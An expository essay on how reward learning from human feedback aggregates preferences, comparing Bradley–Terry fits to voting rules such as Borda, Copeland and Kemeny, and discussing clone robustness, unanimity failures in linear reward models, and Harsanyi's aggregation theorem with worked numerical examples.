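Language models tend to generate the same few answers in many wordings, so the pool can easily become lopsided. Suppose it starts with A, B and C in equal shares, and the developer adds three paraphrases of B. Annotators can't tell them apart from B, so each version wins half its comparisons with the other versions. C is now one response in six, which is less than a fifth, so A replaces B as the winner.

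Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if duplicates of a candidate don't affect the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward learning, where exact copies are easy to remove but close paraphrases aren't. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

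- the new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ

The definition assumes enough data to match the population's true win rates, which separates the effect of the duplicate from sampling error. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, does not satisfy the definition.

Their remedy is to give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the whole response space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted fit then multiplies the loss on each pair by both weights:

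sum over pairs of w(y) × w(z) × (loss on y and z)

The penalty on large scores gets the same weights. The result ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, in which beating a response from a crowded region counts for less. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a new response is added close to the third, it takes most of the third's weight. The new response then has 0.395 and the third has 0.025, while the other two fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, the paraphrases of B divide up B's third, C keeps roughly its own, and B stays in first place.

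Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust as long as each annotator's reward changes only gradually with distance. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but the averages stayed about the same under the weighted fit. They note that this shows the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real datasets.

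The theorem depends on the assumption of gradual change, under which two nearly identical responses should split annotators almost evenly. C counts as a clone of B in the voting theorists' sense. Suppose C is a copy of B with a typo, and the two share half the space while A has the other half. C then has a weight of 0.25, which is still above a fifth, so B wins even under the weighted fit. The theorem doesn't apply because B beats C every time. A tiny flaw that everyone notices can therefore still decide the order of A and B.

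The weights also depend on the chosen measure of similarity. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may be close together in a model's representation of text, but they are not interchangeable. The designer also has to define the whole response space. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in their main experiment and got similar results with other choices, but much of such a cube may not correspond to sensible text. A strange response far from all the others can then get a large weight, which benefits any response that reliably beats it. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the weighted fit moves the designer's burden from detecting duplicates to specifying when responses count as close.

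### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. This changes the voting rule. If the majority is always right about which response the population prefers, every win rate in the data becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins. Ranking by that share is the Copeland rule. In the 60/40 example A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. (There is no finite best fit to these labels, so this version of the result needs the penalty on large scores.)

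The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because a Condorcet winner wins every contest. But it counts a 51 to 49 result the same as a unanimous one. In the example with 23 voters, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each response wins one contest and all three tie, although the margins range from 1 vote to 7. Near-duplicates can still change the result, since adding a paraphrase of Y would give X another win and put X first.

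With few labels per pair, the rule falls between Borda and Copeland. If three randomly chosen users judge each pair in the 60/40 example, the majority label favours A over B 65 per cent of the time, and likewise A over C. A's average win rate is 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so B still wins. With five users per pair, A averages 0.68 and B averages 0.66, so A wins. In this example, adding two annotators per pair to reduce noise also changes which response the model learns to prefer.

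Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates basic majority principles, and argue that the conflict disappears under mild conditions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of their results is that RLHF satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Condorcet consistency means that a Condorcet winner comes first. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority's preferences over all the pairs form a ranking, the scores follow it.

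One label per pair would have this effect by the Copeland argument, because every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1. But a single label can differ from the population's majority preference. Suppose a different randomly chosen user labels each of the three pairs in the 60/40 example. A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, B wins both of its own 40 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle otherwise. Although the fit follows the labels it gets, B ranks first slightly more often than A does.

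A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts and responses, so its shared parameters will probably average the single labels on similar pairs. This would make the effective win rates closer to 60 per cent than to 0 or 100 per cent, and bring back something like the Borda count. The result by Xiao and colleagues is therefore more reassuring about how closely RLHF follows its labels than about whether it follows the majority of users.

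### Choosing the rule by changing the loss

Developers can also change the voting rule without changing the labels. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue that the choice of loss function determines the rule, at least with data on the whole population. They design smooth losses intended to approach the Copeland rule or the Kemeny rule as a smoothing parameter shrinks to zero. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of users' pairwise preferences. In the 60/40 example, A over B over C contradicts 80 preferences (40 users prefer B to A and 40 prefer C to A), B over A over C contradicts 100, and B over C over A contradicts 120, so the Kemeny rule puts A first.

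The standard loss gives a different result because it depends on the size of the gap between scores. When the scores contradict a label, the loss grows as the gap widens, so a large gap between A and C adds a large loss for each label that favours C, even though most users prefer A. Suppose the loss were instead about 1 for each contradicted label and about 0 otherwise, whatever the gap. A could then score far above C without increasing the loss, and minimising the loss would amount to minimising the number of contradicted labels, as Kemeny does.

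A loss like this is harder to train with because it is nearly flat except where two scores are close. If a reward model starts with two responses in the wrong order and a wide gap between their scores, it gets almost no signal to correct them. The standard loss doesn't have this problem, and it also has no false minima when the scores can vary freely. *Differential Voting* includes experiments on how different losses affect optimisation, but they use synthetic preferences, so it is still unclear how well such losses would work on a large reward model with human labels.

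### Consensus or blandness

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same preferences as the 60/40 example, scaled down to five people, and describes it as counterintuitive that the Borda count does not select the majority's favourite. But B is nobody's last choice, so it isn't obviously the wrong answer.

A formula from Siththaranjan and colleagues makes the case for Borda clearer. When people always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. In the 60/40 example, A is at the top for 60 users and the bottom for 40, which averages 0.6. B is in the middle for 60 and at the top for 40, which averages 0.7. Everyone's percentiles run from 0 to 1, so nobody gets more influence by feeling more strongly.

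This gives minorities some protection. If the same 40 users are outvoted on a thousand prompts, the Copeland rule gives them their last choice every time, while Borda never does. But with preferences arranged this way and equal shares of each response, A also wins under Borda once more than two-thirds of users support it.

But percentiles also leave out how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a slight convenience for most users and a serious loss for the few who need it. Giving extra weight to strong feelings would help, but they note that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.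 Annotators can also manipulate Borda by misreporting their rankings, and its worst-case loss of welfare can be large.

A compromise is also the wrong goal when one standard should act as a limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness, so the two criteria behave like two groups of voters. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for one trained on both. When they instead had a model learn a range of possible scores for each response and judged the response by the low end of its range, the rate fell to 13 per cent, with a small drop in accuracy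 on helpfulness. These models don't have free scores, so the Borda theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but pooling the two kinds of label still traded one standard off against the other.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and they cite the old criticism that this rewards blandness. Suppose half of users want a long answer and half want a short one, and the pool also contains a medium answer and a medium answer with mistakes in it:

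| Users | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50 | long, medium, flawed, short |
| 50 | short, medium, flawed, long |

The medium answer wins with a Borda score of 0.67, against 0.5 for the long and short answers, although it is nobody's favourite. That is probably fine for a question about necklaces. For a poem, it may be worse than giving people one of the two versions they would love. A policy trained with a small λ would almost always give the medium version.

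The medium answer leads only because the alternatives include the flawed answer, which everyone ranks below it. Without the flawed answer, the other three tie at 0.5. Borda's tendency to favor compromise would be easier to defend if someone had chosen the alternatives carefully, as they might for a ballot. In reward learning, the alternatives are mostly whatever a model happened to generate.

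## Unanimity and Pareto efficiency in learned rewards

The Borda count never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. This property is called unanimity, and it is one of the weakest conditions economists place on an aggregation rule. Most choices between responses help some people at the expense of others, so judging them means weighing one person's interests against another's. Unanimity requires no such weighing because it applies only when everyone prefers the same response.

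Borda respects unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers y to z. Anyone who prefers z to some third response must prefer y to it, so y's win rate against that response is at least as high as z's. y also wins every comparison with z, so its average win rate is higher, as long as both face the same mix of opponents. In the 60/40 example, B and C do equally well against A, but B always beats C, so B's Borda score is higher. A Bradley–Terry fit in which every response has its own free score ranks responses by their Borda scores, so it respects unanimity too.

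The shared parameters of a real reward model are enough to break this guarantee.

### Scores computed from shared features

The linear social choice model in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is a simple setting in which this happens. As in Dai and Fleisig's proposal, the reward for a response y is a weighted sum of its numerical features x₁(y), …, x_d(y):

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

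Training chooses the weights θ. Developers can build a reward model this way by removing a language model's final layer, freezing the rest and training new weights on the remaining layers' outputs. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the earlier layers as well, so the linear model is a simplified case. Each person in the linear model also has their own weights and ranks responses by the resulting weighted sum.

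The features of a linear reward limit which rankings it can produce. A ranking is feasible if some set of weights on the features produces it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with a single feature that equals 0, 1 and 2 for three responses. A positive weight ranks the responses from 2 down to 0, and a negative weight ranks them from 0 up to 2. No weight produces any of the other four rankings.

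This limit doesn't by itself force a reward model to violate unanimity. Each person's own ranking is feasible by assumption, so a developer could copy any one person's weights and respect every unanimous preference. But the usual training doesn't always find weights that do this.

Suppose training minimises the total of a loss ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over everyone's comparisons. Ge and colleagues prove that this can rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it whenever ℓ meets two conditions:

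- ℓ takes a lower value somewhere than it does at zero.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. (Convex means that its slope never falls as the gap grows.)

The Bradley–Terry loss qualifies, as do two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses. The proof assumes the method has every person's complete ranking, so collecting more labels from the same people about the same responses wouldn't help.

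### A worked example

The proof uses six responses with two features, here called detail and warmth, each measured from some baseline. D, E and F are the main responses, and each has a close variant, marked with a prime. Two-thirds of people rank them D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, from best to worst. The other third, who dislike detail and don't care about warmth, rank them F′, F, E′, E, D′, D. Everyone prefers F′ to F, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

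With specific numbers for the variants, the Bradley–Terry fit has a weight of about 0.42 on detail and 0.09 on warmth:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Borda score | Learned linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| D′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| E′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| F′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | −0.04 |

Free scores would put F′ well above F, but the linear fit puts it slightly below. (The published proof gives the majority equal weights on detail and warmth, which would make them prefer F. Weights of 1 on detail and 3 on warmth produce the ranking that the proof needs.)

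People split two to one on the other 14 pairs. For each of those pairs taken alone, the gap in scores that fits best is log 2, or about 0.69, however much the two responses differ. D and E differ by one unit of detail, which suggests a detail weight of 0.69. But D and F differ by two units of detail and one of warmth, so that weight would make their gap 1.39 before counting warmth. The fit is a compromise among these pairs, with a moderate weight on detail and almost none on warmth. To rank F′ above F, the warmth weight would have to be more than twice the detail weight.

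F and F′ are so similar that their order makes little difference to the total loss. The fitted model gives F′ a 49 per cent chance of beating F, when the true figure is 100. The best weights that bring the two level would raise the total loss by about 0.3 per cent. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the situation to spending a limited budget. A large gap on a disputed pair raises the loss whichever response it favours, so disagreement limits how large the weights can get. Within that limit, common or large differences between responses have the most influence on the weights.

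### Majority labels don't fix it

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. In the linear model, this condition applies only when the majority's ranking is feasible. The ranking is feasible here because two-thirds of people share it, yet the fitted reward reverses the order of F′ and F.

Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels instead of individual ones restores pairwise majority consistency for nearly any non-decreasing loss. But they also show that any linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair still violates unanimity for some populations.

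Suppose there are four features. For each feature, one specialist response scores 1 on it and 0 on the others, and another scores −1 on it and 0 on the others. An all-rounder scores 0.2 on all four. Each of five people ranks some positive specialist first and the all-rounder second. The all-rounder can then beat every specialist by majority, but no weights can put it first, because its score is a fifth of the sum of the weights and so is always below the best specialist's score. The rule must therefore rank some specialist above it. For any specialist the rule might pick, some set of five rankings produces the same majority verdicts but has nobody ranking that specialist first, so everyone prefers the all-rounder to it. The rule can't avoid this mistake because majority verdicts don't distinguish a preference shared by three people from one shared by all five.

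### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues propose a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that also uses the unanimous pairs. It builds a ranking from the top:

1. For every pair of responses, record which one the majority prefers and whether everyone agrees.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of head-to-head contests it wins.
3. Take the response with the highest score and check whether any weights put it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none do, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
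4. Fix that response in first place, then fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses, and continue to the end.

Each check is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software solves quickly. It searches for weights that make the higher response in each required pair outscore the lower one by at least 1.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies majority consistency (a response that more than half of people rank first comes first) and winner monotonicity (the winner still wins if somebody moves it up in their ranking). In the example above, the rule returns the majority's ranking, with F′ above F.

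That ranking also matches the two-thirds majority's preference on all 14 disputed pairs, so the rule fixes the unanimity problem by adopting majority rule, under which a permanent minority can lose every dispute. The rule also violates separability, another reasonable condition, because two groups that each produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined. A linear version of the Kemeny rule satisfies separability but violates unanimity, and adding unanimity as a constraint makes it lose separability. Ge and colleagues leave open which sets of conditions a linear rule can meet together.

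In the worst case, the number of linear programs the rule must solve grows with the square of the number of responses, so 1,000 responses might require about 500,000 programs. The rule needs only the majority preference for each pair of responses and the pairs on which everyone agrees, not anyone's complete ranking. A developer could estimate both from a sample, but a sample can't establish that everyone in a large population agrees.

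The rule also determines only the order of the responses, and many sets of weights give the same order. Policy training uses the size of the gaps between scores as well, so a developer who adopted the rule would still have to choose a scale for the scores. The ordinary fit at least bases that scale on win rates.

### Larger models and different data

Reward models more flexible than linear ones can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, even when people's preferences are linear, unanimity can fail if the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Two features and three people are enough in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

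The counterexamples use more responses as the model grows. The construction uses 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. For a network, it uses 27 at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist. The theorems prove that a problematic set of responses exists for each fixed model, but not that a large model will fail on a typical dataset. If a model is flexible enough to give every response in its training data a separate score, the Borda argument applies again to those responses, but it provides no guarantee for new ones.

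Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the comparisons rather than the model. In a linear model, only the difference between two responses' features matters, and this difference has a direction and a length. They prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, the fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the training data. (At least two people must have different preferences, and the loss must meet some mild conditions.)

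The proof relies on symmetry. With evenly spread data and weights of a given size, a person's loss depends only on the angle between the learned weights and their own, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the learned weights contradict a unanimous preference, turning them towards agreement with it reduces their angle to everyone's weights. This lowers everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

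A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this alone puts F′ above F. But it also gives comparisons between near-identical responses as much influence as comparisons between very different ones, and labels on near-identical responses are probably the noisiest. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because a model may use hundreds of features and the responses it generates won't differ evenly along all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, but leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

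Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but they don't regard that as an obvious defect. Suppose two groups each have their own weights. The condition requires the reward to match the first group's weights exactly if that group has 51 per cent support, and the second group's exactly if the first group's support is 49 per cent. A developer might prefer something in between.

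### The cost of imposing the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and the data as they are and measure how far the scores must depart from a linear reward to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate adjustment s(y), which they call slack, to each response's score. They then look for the weights and adjustments that minimise

sum over responses of |s(y)|

subject to r(y) + s(y) ≥ r(z) + s(z) + η for every pair in which y should beat z. Here η is a small margin, and the weights must lie between −1 and 1. The required pairs are the unanimous ones and the majority ones, minus enough majority pairs to break any cycles. This takes a single linear program, and it always has a solution, even if people's own rankings aren't feasible.

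With m responses, the minimum total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and in some cases it is at least half that. The total therefore means little unless the margin η is also known. Positive slack doesn't prove that a linear reward must violate the axioms, because a smaller margin might have required no slack.

A more practical problem is that the adjustments exist only for responses in the data. To score a new response, the developer has to drop them and use the weights alone, which may break the axioms again. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each required pair that the weights fail to separate by the margin. They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Their main test used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features, and they repeated it after compressing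 the features to smaller numbers. The table gives the share of pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order:

| | Unanimous pairs, 768 features | Other majority pairs, 768 features | Unanimous pairs, 500 features | Other majority pairs, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| Penalised slack method | 0.4% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 16.1% |

With all 768 features, the new method does better on both kinds of pair, and the total slack is only 0.0025 with a margin of 0.00001. But with 150, 200, 250 or 500 features, it reverses more unanimous pairs than the ordinary fit does. Its clearest advantage is in following majorities, which is less surprising because its constraints require that, while Bradley–Terry fits win rates. The test used the same statements that determined the weights, so it doesn't show how either method would handle new ones.

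### Does the failure matter in practice?

Exact unanimity is common only in small groups. The Habermas figures imply that all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the required pairs. If 95 per cent of a population prefers one response, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it 77 per cent of the time, but a hundred will do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely but defend the condition because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. The failure can also occur without perfect agreement. If 95 per cent of people, rather than everyone, preferred F′ to F, the data would favour F′ less strongly, and the fit would still put F first.

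Unanimity is more realistic when the "voters" are principles, because with only a few principles, one response will often be better on all of them. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, written principles guide the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If the learned reward violates unanimity, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another can still get a higher reward.

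The ordinary linear fit reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous pairs. This is probably the best indication here of the problem's size, and it is fairly small, though it comes from one dataset and a frozen set of features. The known counterexamples also involve responses with very similar features and scores. In the six-response example, F's advantage over F′ multiplies its relative probability by only 1.04 when the penalty weight λ is 1, but by 1.46 when λ is 0.1, so strong optimisation can make a small reversal matter.

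A correct reward doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the trained policy also depends on the reference policy. In the 60/40 example, if the reference policy produces C 90 per cent of the time and A and B 5 per cent each, training on the free-score reward at λ = 1 leaves C at 69 per cent and B at 18 per cent, although all 100 users prefer B to C. At λ = 0.1, C almost disappears. Its probability never reaches zero, so strictly speaking the trained policy is never Pareto efficient when the reference policy can produce a response that everyone likes less than another available response.

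A policy can also waste welfare even when none of its responses is worse for everyone than another. Suppose half of users value a long answer at 1, a medium one at 0.9 and a short one at 0, and the other half swap the values for long and short. A reward that scores long and short equally, with medium just below them, violates no unanimous preference between responses. With a small λ, the policy would give long and short answers about half the time each, so each user's average utility would be about 0.5, compared with 0.9 if the policy always gave the medium answer. The Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem is more demanding because it applies to lotteries as well as to single responses.

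## Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of utilities

If unanimity applies only to single responses, it can't rule out a coin toss between long and short answers, even when everyone would rather have the medium one. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows that if individuals and the social objective are all rational about risk, and the objective also respects unanimous preferences over lotteries such as this coin toss, then the objective must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

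### The theorem and its proof

"Rational about risk" means satisfying the expected-utility axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences over lotteries must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy independence, which means that someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q still prefers P after both are mixed in the same proportions with any third lottery. This is a different condition from Arrow's independence. Anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Suppose a user ranks A over B over C and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. If we set the utility of A at 1 and C at 0, B's utility is 0.9. The 1 and 0 are arbitrary, because multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

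Now let u₁, …, u_n be the utilities of n people and v the utility function of the social objective. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, states the theorem as an equivalence. The objective is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, exactly when there are numbers a₁, …, a_n and b such that, for every response x,

v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + a_nu_n(x) + b

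If the objective also favours any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, all the weights can be positive. They aren't always unique. In the 60/40 example, if the 60 all have the same utility function, only their combined weight matters.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note, but there are several sound ones. A short one supposes that v is not a weighted sum plus a constant. Linear algebra then guarantees a number d(x) for each response such that

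- the numbers d(x) add up to zero
- for each person i, the products d(x)u_i(x) add up to zero
- the products d(x)v(x) don't add up to zero

The d(x) sum to zero, so some are positive and some negative. If we rescale them so that the positive ones add up to 1, the positive values are the probabilities of a lottery P, and the negative values, with their signs reversed, are the probabilities of a lottery Q. Everyone has the same expected utility from P and Q, but the expected value of the social objective differs between them, which contradicts unanimity.

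Suppose, for example, that D's utility for every person equals A's plus B's minus C's. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin toss over A and B and a coin toss over C and D. The objective must therefore give the two tosses the same expected value, so v(D) must equal v(A) + v(B) − v(C).

### Why designers find it attractive

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so the reward part of the RLHF objective satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy does not, because it isn't linear in the probabilities. A designer who maximises expected reward implicitly accepts Harsanyi's premise about the social objective. If the designer also wants to respect unanimous preferences over lotteries, they can choose only the weights.

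Conversely, a policy that maximises a sum of utilities with positive weights is Pareto efficient, since any policy that was better for someone and worse for no one would have a higher sum. If the policy can randomise freely over a finite list of responses, every efficient policy also maximises some such sum. Maximising Borda scores doesn't guarantee efficiency. When the long, medium and short answers have equal Borda scores and the reward is the Borda score, a coin toss between the long and short answers has the same expected reward as the medium answer, even though everyone prefers the medium answer.

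No trained reward satisfies the indifference condition exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an objective that satisfies it approximately is still approximately a weighted sum of utilities.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to a social objective. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to one indivisible treatment, and giving it to either is equally good for society. The independence axiom then implies that a fair coin toss between them is exactly as good as giving the treatment to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites Diamond among those who doubt that axioms of individual rationality should govern an ordering of what is better overall.

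The objection applies to language models too. A weighted sum of expected utilities is linear in the policy's probabilities, so there is always a single response that maximizes it. If 51 users want a long answer, 49 want a short one and the stakes are equal, the policy that maximizes the sum always gives the long one.

One reply is that how a decision is made is part of its outcome. Ben losing a fair toss and Ben losing because somebody picked Ann are then different outcomes, and preferring the toss violates no axiom. This is a good reply for hospitals, but a reward model that scores only the text of a response gives both outcomes the same score. Another reply is that the preference for tossing is unstable. If the toss is strictly better than giving Ann the treatment, there seems to be a reason to toss again once the coin lands in Ann's favour.

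When a chatbot answers thousands of prompts, chance may matter less than whether the same people keep losing. Alternating between long and short answers would give both groups some of the answers they prefer without any randomness. Rules such as maximin and Nash welfare can favour alternating when they are applied to each person's total utility over all the prompts.

### When people disagree about the facts

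Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Without that assumption, unanimity can be spurious. Suppose savers and borrowers are considering a plan whose payoffs depend on interest rates. If rates rise, savers gain 1 and borrowers lose 2, and if rates fall, the payoffs are reversed. Savers are 90 per cent sure that rates will rise, and borrowers are 90 per cent sure that they will fall. Each side expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both favour the plan, although the two sides together are certain to lose 1.

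In the 1990s Philippe Mongin proved that the conflict is general. As Peitler and Schlag summarise it, when people's probabilities differ as well as their tastes, a social objective can't both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. Some economists respond by weakening the rationality requirement and others by weakening unanimity. Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue for weakening unanimity because people have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. An AI system built on this view would take utilities from its users and probabilities from its own best forecasts. It would reject the savers' and borrowers' plan over the objections of both groups.

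Critch and colleagues took the other route in their work on negotiable reinforcement learning, which keeps unanimity and lets each person's own beliefs count. Let w_i be person i's initial weight, and P_i(h) the probability that this person gave in advance to the observations h. An efficient policy maximises

sum over people and observations of w_i × P_i(h) × (i's expected utility given h)

So once h has happened, the policy should act as if person i's weight were w_i × P_i(h). People whose predictions come true gain influence. If savers and borrowers start with equal weights and rates rise, savers have 90 per cent of the weight from then on. Both sides would agree to this beforehand, because each expects its own prediction to come true.

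This shows that fixed weights are generally inefficient when beliefs differ, at least if efficiency is judged by each person's own beliefs. But the arrangement is itself the kind of bet that made the savers' and borrowers' agreement suspect. Borrowers who misjudged interest rates also lose influence over everything the system does later, including matters unrelated to interest rates.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

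Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in it describe choices under risk, and nothing in the axioms says that they measure how well off people are. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's welfare is measurable, and that both are cautious, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare:

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
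|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 100 | 16 | 116 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Response Y | 64 | 49 | 113 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

A utilitarian who counts welfare chooses X, but the equally weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for Y. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, would also choose Y.

Harsanyi rejected the distinction, calling it a "camouflage operation" to use someone's utility function to represent their interests while refusing to call it their welfare. He also pointed out that differences in this kind of utility correspond to differences in behaviour. A person gains more by moving from B to A than from D to C exactly when they prefer a coin toss between A and D to one between B and C.

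Greaves offers another defence of Harsanyi, on which the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't settle how to compare the sizes of one person's gains, so there was no definite quantity that Harsanyi failed to measure. He supplied a unit and then showed that overall good, measured in that unit, is a sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen formally. They start from an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, W₁ + … + W_n, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The extended ranking has a utility function that rises with total welfare, so it is f(W₁ + … + W_n) for some increasing f. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of individual utilities, each of which is some increasing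 function f_i of that person's welfare:

f(W₁ + … + W_n) = a₁f₁(W₁) + … + a_nf_n(W_n)

If people's welfare levels can vary independently enough, each person's utility must be a straight-line function of their welfare, so it measures the same thing in different units. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then also maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking extends. Cautious people like Ann and Ben would each prefer a certain welfare of 36 to a coin toss between 100 and 0. If one toss determines the result for both, their expected total is 100, against 72 for the safe option. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare must therefore choose the toss, against the wishes of both. So the argument excludes the case Sen and Weymark have in mind. Hosoya draws the opposite lesson from a similar result. He combines Harsanyi's theorem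 with a parallel one about strength of preference and proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for everyone. Since the two seem unrelated, he concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

A designer can avoid some of this debate by aiming only to respect people's attitudes to risk, without claiming to measure welfare. But standard RLHF doesn't collect those attitudes, since annotators compare responses rather than lotteries. Whether elicited preferences could measure welfare is a separate problem.

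### Two utility tables for the 60/40 example

The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights. One user could have a million times the weight of every other user, and the objective would still meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on the question of welfare, concedes this.

The 60/40 example shows how much can depend on it. In the mild case, the 60 only slightly prefer A to B:

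| Mild case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 60 | 94 | 20 |

In the strong case, they like B hardly more than C:

| Strong case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 60 | 26 | 10 |

Each person ranks the responses the same way in both cases, but B has the highest total in the mild case and A has the highest total in the strong case.

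Only one of the two differences between the tables reflects a difference in preferences. The 60 value B differently in the two cases, and choices between lotteries would reveal this. In the mild case they would accept B over a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C, and in the strong case they would choose the lottery. The 40 have the same preferences in both cases, even over lotteries, because 0, 0.5 and 0.25 are half of 0, 1 and 0.5. No choice that one of them makes could show which set of numbers is right. Yet, as before, rescaling can change the winner. With utilities of 0, 1.5 and 0.75 for the 40 in the strong case, B wins by 66 to 60.

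Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He said an impartial observer should choose as if they had an equal chance of being any member of society, which leads to maximising average utility. But such an observer has to know how being one of the 60 with A compares with being one of the 40 with B, and the theorem leaves that comparison open.

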